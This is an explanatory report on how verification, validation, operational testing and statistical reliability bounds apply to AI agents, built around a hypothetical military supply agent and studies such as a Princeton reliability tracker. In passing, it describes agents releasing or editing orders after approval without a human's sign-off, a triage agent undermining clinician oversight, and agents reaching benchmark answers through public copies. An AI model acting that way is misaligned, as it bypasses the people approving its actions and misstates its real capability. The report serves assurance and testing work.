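# Assurance evidence for AI agents: what verification, validation and operational testing can establish

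## What assurance means and why AI agents make it harder

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers build that confidence from evidence, such as test results, simulations and mathematical proofs, and from an argument linking the evidence to a decision, such as whether to certify an aircraft or field a weapon. An AI agent is a system in which a learned model chooses a series of actions, usually through software tools, to reach a goal. Organisations now give such agents consequential work. Much of the evidence that engineers rely on for ordinary software means less for an agent, partly because an agent may act differently when given the same task again.

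*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, treats assurance as a matter of degree, not a guarantee. A decision-maker should want more evidence when a failure would be more likely or more harmful, when more copies are in service, and when they run for more hours. Transatlantic airliners need a great deal of assurance, while a handful of machines in brief use need little. Without enough assurance, people may field an unsafe system or hold back a sound one and lose the benefit.

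A hypothetical military supply agent reads requests from units in the field, queries stock databases and drafts transport orders, which a supply officer approves or rejects. Its most important rule is that it must never release an order without human approval.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that the system and its specification serve the real need where the system is used. Dstl phrases these as the questions "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?"

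Suppose the specification for the supply agent requires every draft order to carry a stock number, a quantity and a destination. A tester who checks drafts for those three fields is verifying. A second tester, who watches convoy planners use the orders at a depot and discovers that they also need a delivery priority, is validating, and has found that the specification was wrong even though the agent met it. The *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that validation requires knowledge of the user and the context, while verification does not. A supplier can therefore verify the agent against the contract in its own offices but cannot validate it alone. The definitions of these terms are still changing. When NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) in August, it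 first asked readers to comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

Defence organisations also distinguish tests by when they happen and who takes part. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check technical requirements. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives it four purposes: characterising performance, characterising risk, informing the engineers, and informing the officials who manage the purchase. For the supply agent, developmental testing might mean feeding it several hundred archived requests with known right answers and tracing each bad draft to its cause.

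In operational testing, typical users work with the whole system in realistic conditions to judge whether it serves its mission. Congress defined it in section 139 of Title 10 of the US Code as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Here a supply battalion would use the agent throughout an exercise, with tired clerks, a patchy network, and requests full of abbreviations that the engineers never saw. Developmental test results do not establish how the agent will perform in that exercise. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned in a report on military testing (CNAS (2025)) that technical measures of a module or a system may not track operational performance.

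### The parts of an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a learned component whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. On its own, the model only turns text into text. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the surrounding software makes it an agent by running it in a loop. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model proposes the next action. The supply agent has six parts that a tester needs to distinguish.

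| Part | In the supply agent | How it can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that picks each next step | A new version may read the same request differently |
| Instructions | Standing text that sets out the job and the rules | A reworded rule can shift what counts as urgent |
| Tools | The stock query and the order form | A database may return yesterday's figures |
| Memory | Notes carried over from earlier requests | One wrong note about a depot can affect every later order |
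| Permissions | What the agent's account can read, write and release | An account without release rights cannot release an order, whatever the model chooses |
| Human approver | The supply officer | An officer with hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them |

The permissions row shows why testing the model alone establishes so little. Two depots could run the same model with the same instructions, but at one a single bad choice by the model could cause an unapproved release, while at the other the agent's account would be unable to make an unapproved release. The approver matters just as much. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, whose work the next pages draw on, discuss a medical triage agent that passes risky cases to a clinician and closes the rest itself.

 

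*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent can fail by suppressing cases that need review, or by sending so many for review that human oversight stops working in practice.

Official guidance and research on agents both support testing the whole system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate the complete system, the human-machine team, and the model's interaction with other components. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects and argued that developers should go beyond checking single features and test whether entire workflows stay within their intended boundaries.

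The American documents largely leave out the supply agent. The manual on operational testing excludes generative AI, which includes language models. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) excludes business systems that do not physically act. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems does discuss generative AI, but mainly to describe its testing as "still in its infancy".

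### Why one passed test goes a long way in ordinary software

Suppose a conventional program assigns a second truck to any load above 1,000 kilograms. A tester enters 1,200, gets two trucks, and can check that answer against the written rule. From that one result, the tester can conclude that the program will give the same answer to the same input tomorrow. It will very probably give the right answer for 1,300 too, since the same line of code handles both, so the tester can concentrate on the boundary at 1,000. The function will also behave the same way inside a larger program as long as the connections between the parts hold. The Department of Defense puts older, rule-based AI in the same category, calling it "just software" from a tester's point of view.

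Test results for a learned component are weaker evidence of how it will behave in nearby untested conditions. Standard test designs sample some conditions and interpolate between them, assuming that behaviour changes smoothly. This assumption mostly holds for aircraft, and where it fails, such as near the speed of sound, testers can use physics to work out where to look. According to the guidebook, no theory predicts where sudden changes lie for most machine learning, and small changes in input can produce sharply different outputs. Standard test designs therefore tend to make a learned component look more predictable than it is. An agent chains many such outputs together and acts on each one.

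### Five mismatches

Mirto and colleagues reviewed the literature on validating agents and described five ways agents' behaviour departs from the assumptions of classical testing.

They call the first a mismatch of determinacy. Repeat a classical test and the result should repeat. With an agent, randomness in the model, plans that depend on what earlier steps turned up, and tools that are sometimes unavailable can send two runs down different paths from the same start. (A run is one execution of the agent on one test situation.) The object to judge is therefore the trajectory, the full sequence of actions and observations in a run, which Mirto and colleagues write as

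τ = ((s₀, a₀, m₀), …, (s_T, a_T, m_T))

where s is the state of the agent and its surroundings at each step, a is the action, and m is a record of such things as the tool, the time and any handover to a human. A tester has to decide which differences between trajectories are acceptable. Whether the supply agent queries the northern or the southern depot first hardly matters. If it seeks approval on nine runs and skips it on the tenth, that matters a great deal.

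Testing each part of an agent system separately can miss faults in the sequence of steps. Suppose the stock query, the order form and the approval screen have each passed their tests. The agent drafts an order for forty batteries, gets approval, checks the stock again, finds sixty, and changes the quantity before the order is sent. Every part worked, but the change came after approval.

That edited order also shows a problem of specification. Even with a rule like "Never release an order without human approval", someone must decide whether approval of forty batteries covers sixty. Other goals are far looser, such as "escalate appropriately", an example from Mirto and colleagues, or picking a sensible substitute when a part is out of stock. Dstl explains that in a traditional system, broad intentions are broken down into precise low-level requirements, which testers can check one by one and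 combine into a judgement about the whole. In AI-based systems that breakdown is much less precise, so the pieces of evidence do not combine as well.

An agent's environment is also harder to keep constant during testing. Programmers usually test software against fixed data and stand-ins for outside services, but an agent's behaviour depends on live services, changing data and people's replies. Research has mostly dealt with simpler settings. Of the 262 papers in the review, 175 concern systems in simulated environments and 54 concern systems in real ones. No human takes part in 190 of the 262 papers, which is a problem for anyone assuring an agent whose main safeguard is a human approver.

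Classical testing treats correctness as something to establish before release, but after release the supply agent keeps accumulating notes, its supplier updates the model, and a depot changes its stock codes. Any of these changes can undermine the original evidence without producing a failed test, because nobody has run the tests again. Dstl advises retesting whenever the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes.

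Mirto and colleagues concede that much of this is familiar: people who test distributed software have dealt with unrepeatable behaviour for decades, and engineers who build control systems for physical plant are used to changing environments. They also accept that their "classical" column describes a simplified kind of testing, and that good practice never took working parts as proof of a working system. They regard three things as new, or newly severe: nobody can list all the acceptable trajectories in advance; instructions and tool descriptions in everyday language serve as contracts although no one has specified them formally; and memory makes behaviour depend on history. This narrower claim is more convincing. Component tests are still useful for checking the stock query or the approval log, but showing that the parts work is not enough to support a claim about whole trajectories.

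The five mismatches come from a study that maps the literature. One reviewer screened 4,767 distinct database records and 49 candidates from other routes, and kept 262 papers from January 2019 to March 2026. By main concern, 105 dealt with behaviour, 61 with safety, 47 with groups of agents, 35 with regulation and 14 with whether evidence stays valid over time. As the authors stress, these counts don't measure the strength of the evidence in the papers, and nobody graded the papers for quality. The small share on whether evidence stays valid over time is partly due to the recent growth in the literature. Such papers made up seven of the 53 from before 2025 and seven of the 209 since.

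Of the 105 papers on behaviour, 97 contributed benchmarks (scored sets of tasks) and none contributed an assurance case, which is a structured argument from evidence to a stated claim. A single reviewer assigned those labels, so the figures may not be exact, but the imbalance is large. The case for the mismatches rests on reasoning and on examples from applied studies. There is still little evidence about the trajectories of agents in actual service.

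### Two thousand clean runs

Testers now put the supply agent through 200 scenarios, each made up of a task, a starting state and an environment. They run every scenario ten times because the agent may act differently each time. After each run, a grader (here, a program that reads the release log) checks for orders released without a recorded approval. It finds none in 2,000 runs.

The 2,000 clean runs are better evidence than a single pass through the 200 scenarios would have been. But they cover only those scenarios and this version of the agent, and the grader would pass an order the agent had edited after approval. Dstl's guide warns that testers who find nothing wrong probably have not looked hard enough. The officer who must decide whether to connect the agent to live depots needs to know what the clean runs show.

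## Where variation in an agent's behaviour comes from and how it is measured

How much the testers learn from running each scenario ten times depends on how much the supply agent's behaviour varies from run to run, and why. Some of the variation comes from a deliberate random draw in the software. More comes from the computers that serve the model, the databases the agent queries and the notes in its memory. A small difference from any of these sources can grow during a run.

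### From a random word to a different trajectory

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the supply agent has to label a request, and its model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.7 and "routine" 0.3. In ten runs, the agent will label the request routine about three times. Users can often adjust the draw through a setting called temperature. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

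In practice, identical requests often don't produce identical results, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He traced most of the problem to server load, rather than to parallel calculations on a graphics processor finishing in an unpredictable sequence, as many engineers had assumed. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests twice will produce the same numbers. But servers group requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The same request can therefore yield slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet, which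 can change which token is most likely when two are almost tied.

An AI lab gave a large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the affected operations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The fix makes the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after the engineers improved one component. They had not yet put much effort into optimising the fix. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic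 Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a version for SGLang, a program for serving models. An organisation that runs its own model can therefore have repeatable text if it accepts slower answers. One that rents a model over the internet depends on the supplier to make the change, and a new processor or software version may still alter the numbers.

Even a perfectly repeatable model will act differently if its tools return something different. Some of this variation is desirable. If a depot had forty batteries in the morning and has twelve in the afternoon, the supply agent should draft a different order. Other changes in what the tools return carry no new information but can still cause an agent to make mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of a flight database that changes the order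 of its fields and the format of its dates after an update. Testers can prevent such changes by using a frozen copy of the stock database, but the agent will encounter them in service.

Memory makes the order of the runs matter. If the supply agent keeps notes from the first run of a scenario, it starts the second from a different state, so the second run does not repeat the first. Testers can wipe the notes before each run, but those runs won't show how the agent behaves after collecting notes for six months.

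These differences can all grow over a long trajectory. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that agents fixing reported problems in software projects often take more than 40 steps. An agent may misread an instruction at the first step without anyone noticing until it is stuck in a loop. Suppose an agent had a 1% chance of taking an unusual action at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 40 steps, the chance of at least one such action would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. Many of these actions would do no harm, but each would change what the model reads at every later step.

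### Repeatable is not the same as correct

An agent's results can vary between runs of one scenario and between scenarios. If the supply agent handles a request for forty batteries correctly in seven runs out of ten, its results vary between runs. If it handles that request correctly every time but fails whenever a part is out of stock and it has to choose a substitute, its results vary between scenarios. Fixing the random draw, the arithmetic, the tools and the memory removes only the variation between runs.

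Repeatable runs are still useful to testers. Huo and colleagues compare agent tests to flaky software tests, which pass one day and fail the next although the program hasn't changed. A tester who sees a single unapproved release may not be able to tell whether it was caused by a defect, chance or a fault in the stock database. With a repeatable model, a frozen database and a saved copy of the agent's memory, the tester can replay the failure, change one instruction and see whether it goes away.

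Repeatability doesn't make the agent right about the next request. If a repeatable agent releases an order without approval, it will do so every time it gets the same input. It may also behave well on "forty batteries" but differently when a clerk types "40 btys", because that is a new input. Ten runs of a fully repeatable agent on one scenario produce the same result, so the 2,000 clean runs would provide only 200 distinct observations. The testers would learn more by replacing the nine repeat runs of each request with nine rewordings.

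Switching off the random draw for the tests and switching it on again in service would also be a mistake, because the tests would then measure a configuration that nobody uses.

### Four measures

Suppose a tester has T scenarios, and let pₜ be the agent's probability of success on scenario t. The tester estimates pₜ from the share of runs that pass. If runs of the same scenario are independent, the tester can calculate four common measures from these probabilities.

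| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | (1/T) Σ pₜ | Chance that one run succeeds |
| pass@k | (1/T) Σ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ] | Chance that at least one of k runs succeeds |
| pass^k | (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ | Chance that all k runs succeed |
| Outcome consistency | (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)² | 1 if every scenario always passes or always fails; 0 if every scenario is a coin toss |

The difference between pass@k and pass^k is large in practice. Pass@8 suits a programmer who can generate eight drafts of a function, test them all and keep one that works. Pass^8 is more useful for the supply agent, because every run may send a truck somewhere. With few runs, raising the observed success rate to the eighth power overestimates pass^8 on average. Testers can instead calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run passed. For c passes in n runs, this is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k)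 is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The method needs at least k runs per scenario, so estimating pass^8 takes at least eight.

Mean success is not enough, because two agents with the same mean can fail in different ways. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every scenario, while agent B always succeeds on 90% of the scenarios and always fails on the other 10%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
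|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

For both agents, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. This variance is entirely between runs of the same scenario for A and entirely between scenarios for B. Outcome consistency reflects only the variance between runs, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is the variance between runs of one scenario. A score of 0.64 is the lowest an agent with 90% mean success can get, because the score is lowest when failures are spread evenly across scenarios.

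Agent B is usually easier to assure. One run per scenario shows which of the tested scenarios it fails. If the failures have something in common, such as requests that need a substitute part, the organisation can send those requests to a human clerk and let the agent handle the rest. Agent A can fail on any request, including one it handled correctly yesterday. The organisation therefore can't divide the work this way, and someone has to check every order.

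This advantage depends on recognising the scenarios where B fails before the agent acts. If those scenarios share no visible feature, a new request has a 10% risk of failure with either agent. B's failures may also affect the same people every time. A workshop that mostly orders substitute parts, for example, might never get a correct order. Agent A is better where a reliable check can catch a bad result before it does damage, because a second or third attempt will probably succeed, while B would fail again.

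High consistency does not imply high accuracy. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a table of results on a set of general-assistant tasks, lists two agents with the same outcome consistency of 0.70, but one solved 71.5% of the tasks and the other 34.7%.

### How reliable current agents are

Those results come from a study by Rabanser and colleagues, a team centred on Princeton University who wanted to measure reliability separately from average success. They looked at how engineers in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control judge reliability, and chose twelve metrics across four dimensions.

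| Dimension | Metrics | How the team measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time and money | Five runs of each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Tool faults; changed environment; reworded instructions | Success rate under the disturbance, divided by the normal success rate |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score | The agent's own confidence in its result, from 0 to 100, compared with the real result |
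| Safety | Compliance; severity of harm | A language model's judgement of which rules the agent broke and how serious the breach was |

The three predictability metrics are calibration, discrimination and the Brier score. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two. The team calculates it as 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

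The final version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026; the February 2026 preprint covered 14. The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline's customer service clerk and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. They set the temperature to zero where they could, but the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not offer that setting. To test robustness, they simulated faults in 20% of tool calls, changed the format of data and tool interfaces, and had a language model reword each task five ways.

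A Princeton team concluded that reliability improved much less than accuracy. In late November 2026, accuracy in its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ranged from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. On τ-bench, newer models brought small improvements. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

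The exact size of that gap deserves some caution because it depends on how the team built the overall score, which is an equal average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Between the agents with the highest and lowest overall scores, consistency differs by 0.10, robustness by 0.02 and the Brier score by 0.41. More than three quarters of the difference in reliability comes from the Brier score, which uses the agents' ratings of their own work. The Brier score also rises with accuracy. For example, an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a Brier score equal to its success rate. Robustness was already close to its ceiling for many models.

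The separate metrics are more useful to someone assuring an agent. Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, so even the most consistent agent gave mixed results on some tasks. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but several did worse when the instructions were reworded. Scores for reworded instructions ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. At 0.76, an agent solves about a quarter fewer tasks when a user phrases them differently, so good results on one wording may not carry over to another. The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.54, so a supply officer could not have used its confidence ratings to decide which drafts to read closely.

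Greater capability can make an agent less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often matched or beat larger ones from the same family on consistency. They suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a rule violation and the average severity of violations. They leave this score out of overall reliability because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time should not earn a high mark for behaving safely the other 99%. Instead, they treat safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere cannot offset.

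Averaging can hide violations. One agent in the tracker has a safety score of 0.97 but commits violations on 6% of tasks, with an average severity of about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the worst. If the supply agent released 6% of its orders without approval, no officer would connect it to a live depot. The ratings also come from a language model, which the team acknowledges can make mistakes.

### A corrected formula and its limits

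The preprint's formula for outcome consistency contained a mistake. It divided an estimate of the variance between runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate. For pass-or-fail results, that ratio was above 1 whenever the runs disagreed, so any task with mixed results scored zero. Four readers independently reported the problem, and the Princeton team replaced the formula with (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate. A task with four passes in five runs now scores 0.36. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan gave the range of 30% to 75% when they announced the study in *New Paper*, before the correction.

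The new formula describes the five runs that took place, but assurance is about future runs, and for those its scores are too high. A task whose outcome is a coin toss will score 0.20 on average over five runs, because five tosses can't split evenly. Adjusting for this would lower the published range of 0.55 to 0.87 to about 0.44 to 0.84. Confidence bounds address how far a limited number of runs can support a claim about future ones.

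The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one set of surrounding software for each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. Using temperature zero may have made some agents look steadier than they would be in normal use. While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could reach GAIA's answers, for example through copies on public websites, and closed the loopholes. None of the 15 models came out after May 2026, so the results do not directly cover newer models.

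Rabanser and colleagues also say their wider conclusion could fail if accuracy gets high enough to make unpredictable failures tolerably rare. Arithmetic supports this, since an agent with 99% mean success cannot score below 0.96 on outcome consistency. They think that autonomous work with high stakes would need 99.9% to 99.999%, and doubt that agents built on language models are on track to get there. They concede that extending the current trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in about three years. They expect slower progress because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the one before, but their data cannot show whether this is right.

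### When variation does no harm

Agents in the study tended to choose a similar mix of actions each time but carry them out in a different order. Scores for the mix ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and those for the order from 0.58 to 0.78. A low score for order is not always a fault, because an agent that can take several routes may get round an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving these metrics out of the overall score where such flexibility is useful.

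Whether the sequence of steps matters depends on what could happen between them. In one of the team's examples, an agent that fills customers' orders sometimes checks the stock before charging the credit card and sometimes charges the card first. Both sequences complete the order if nothing goes wrong. But if the connection drops halfway, charging first can leave a customer paying for something that is out of stock.

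A grader that compares every run with a single reference trajectory would therefore reject many good runs. It is better to write down the conditions that every acceptable trajectory must meet. For the supply agent, one such condition is that an officer approves each order after its last change. This condition would catch the order that went from forty batteries to sixty.

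## How much a series of successful tests proves

The officer who must decide about the live depots has 2,000 test runs without an unapproved release. A perfect agent would always produce that record, but an agent that releases one order in 1,000 without approval would also produce it about one time in seven. So the officer needs to know how bad an agent could be and still have a fair chance of passing.

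### The bound from zero failures

Let p be the failure probability, here the chance that one run drawn from real use ends in an unapproved release. An agent gets through one run cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which a clean series would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. For 2,000 runs without a failure, it is 0.15%. An officer who wanted 99% confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6 and get a bound of 0.23%.

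The depots send the agent 500 requests a day, or 182,500 a year. At the upper bound of 0.15%, it would release about 270 orders a year without approval. The tests can't rule that out, though the true number may well be zero.

The 95% means that an agent with a failure probability above 0.15% would pass the whole series at most 5% of the time. The officer can't conclude from this alone that there is a 95% chance this agent's failure probability is below 0.15%. That conclusion would also require an estimate of how likely good and bad agents were before the tests began.

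The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble those the depots will send, which is a large assumption, and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader missed half the unapproved releases, the bound would double to 0.3%. The 2,000 runs give no bound for orders edited after approval, because this grader passes them.

### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten scenarios

The formula also assumes independent runs, but these runs came in 200 groups of ten. If the request for forty batteries has passed nine times, it will probably pass a tenth time, so the tenth run adds little evidence. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview ten people on each of 200 streets. They divide the sample size by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group.

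For an agent, ρ is the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between scenarios. In the earlier comparison, ρ is 0 for agent A, which can fail on any request, and 1 for agent B, which always fails on the same requests.

| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | 95% bound | Unapproved releases a year at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 270 |
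| 0.5 | 5.5 | 364 | 0.8% | 1,500 |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 1.5% | 2,700 |

The middle row is approximate because the design effect is a correction for variances, not for results with no failures. If failure rates across scenarios follow a beta distribution, a common modelling choice, the bound at ρ = 0.5 is closer to 0.5%.

Testers would normally estimate ρ from their results, but 2,000 identical results have no variance, so the testers have to assume a value. A fully repeatable agent has a ρ of 1 by construction. For an agent with a random draw, testers might argue for a lower value based on how other kinds of failure cluster, such as wrong quantities, but unapproved releases may not cluster in the same way. Without a good argument for a lower value, the defensible bound is 1.5%, ten times the figure from the simple formula.

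Testers can fix this with little extra effort by running 2,000 different requests once each. This gives a bound of 0.15% without assuming anything about ρ, provided that the requests really are different. Generating them from 200 templates by swapping the part numbers would bring the clustering back.

### The price of a strict target

By the same formula, a target failure rate of p requires about 3/p clean runs. A target of one failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 clean runs, and one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The stricter target is equivalent to 99.999% reliability, the top of the range that Rabanser and colleagues thought high-stakes autonomous work would need. The supply agent could meet that target and still release an order without approval about twice a year.

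One failure raises the number of runs required for the 10⁻⁵ limit to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. Testers have to choose in advance how many runs to do and how many failures to allow. If they plan for 300,000 runs and extend to 474,000 only when they see a failure, an agent right at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. Bev Littlewood and David Wright showed in 1997 that, after a fault is repaired, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the tally and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the count, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) recount in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

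For an agent, 300,000 runs may be feasible. If a run takes ten minutes, 100 copies running at once could finish in three weeks. Finding 300,000 distinct, realistic requests and grading the results would be harder. The depots take 600 days to produce that many requests.

Aviation has much stricter targets. Civil airliners must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini point out that this target is reasonable because it leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years of flying. But nobody can test whether a system meets it. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers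 would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

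By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, testing takes less time if a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time drops to about 16 months. Some agents are somewhat similar, because they handle a modest number of tasks and testers can run many copies around the clock. But Butler and Finelli warn that systems that act rarely usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to check every answer, and both problems apply to agents.

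On Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, if all we know about a system is that it has worked for a period t₀ without failing, the chance that it will keep working for a further period t is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has even odds of lasting as long again. The supply agent's 2,000 clean runs amount to four days' work. On that evidence alone, it has even odds of getting through the next four days without failing, and about a 1% chance of getting through a year.

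The best-known version of the argument is about self-driving cars. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, at 95% confidence, that they were as safe as human drivers. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports their answer as 275 million miles, which is again 3/p, where p is the death rate per mile.

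Adding a second system to check the first doesn't get round these limits. As Butler and Finelli explain, multiplying the two failure rates works only if the systems fail independently, and testing can't practically show that they do. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and probably never find out. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. An organisation that uses one language model to check another's orders has the same problem.

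Engineers still use statistical testing despite this difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems, highly recommends it for its strictest safety level but also warns that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

### Starting from a belief

The calculations so far ignore how the system works. Engineers usually know something about this, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible rate, and nobody has evidence that detailed. When the tests produce few or no failures, the details the assessor made up can determine the answer.

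In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁵". Many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Zhao and colleagues proved which prior that is. Let ε be the rate that the developers aimed for, θ the assessor's belief that they achieved it, and p the looser target that the assessor wants to confirm. After n clean runs, the assessor can be confident that the failure rate is no worse than p to at least this degree:

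θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula comes from a worst case in which the system is either exactly as good as ε or only just worse than p, where testing is least likely to expose a bad system. Any other way of distributing the same belief leaves the assessor at least as confident.

Suppose the officer wants 95% confidence that the supply agent's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁴, and starts with some belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵. Under the ordinary bound, the officer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

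| Prior belief that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An officer who is 90% sure at the start needs less than a third of the runs that the ordinary bound requires, while one who is 50% sure needs more than the bound requires. An officer who starts 95% sure needs no tests, because they already believe the claim. No number of clean runs will support a rate below 10⁻⁵, since the officer's starting belief doesn't cover lower rates. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. An assessor who was 90% sure that a car was 100 times safer than a human driver would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million, but one who was 10% sure would need 476 million.

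The saving also depends on having no failures. If one run fails, the officer who needed 8,300 runs needs about 261,000. This calculation uses the lowest failure rate that Zhao and colleagues allow in their car example, 10⁻¹⁵. A system that good would almost never fail, so in the worst case the failure counts heavily against the agent being good.

Picking a standard prior for convenience does not avoid the problem. Salako and Muhammad compared conservative inference with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To be 99% sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor with the uniform prior needs 4,602 clean tests. For the conservative method, Salako and Muhammad kept only how much of that prior's belief lay below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. The assessor then needs 46,861 clean tests. After nine failures, the requirement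 is 46,239 tests with the uniform prior and 245,460 with the conservative method. The example is harsh because a uniform prior puts 99.99% of the belief above 10⁻⁴, but it shows how much of the apparent evidence can come from the prior's assumed shape.

### What could justify the belief

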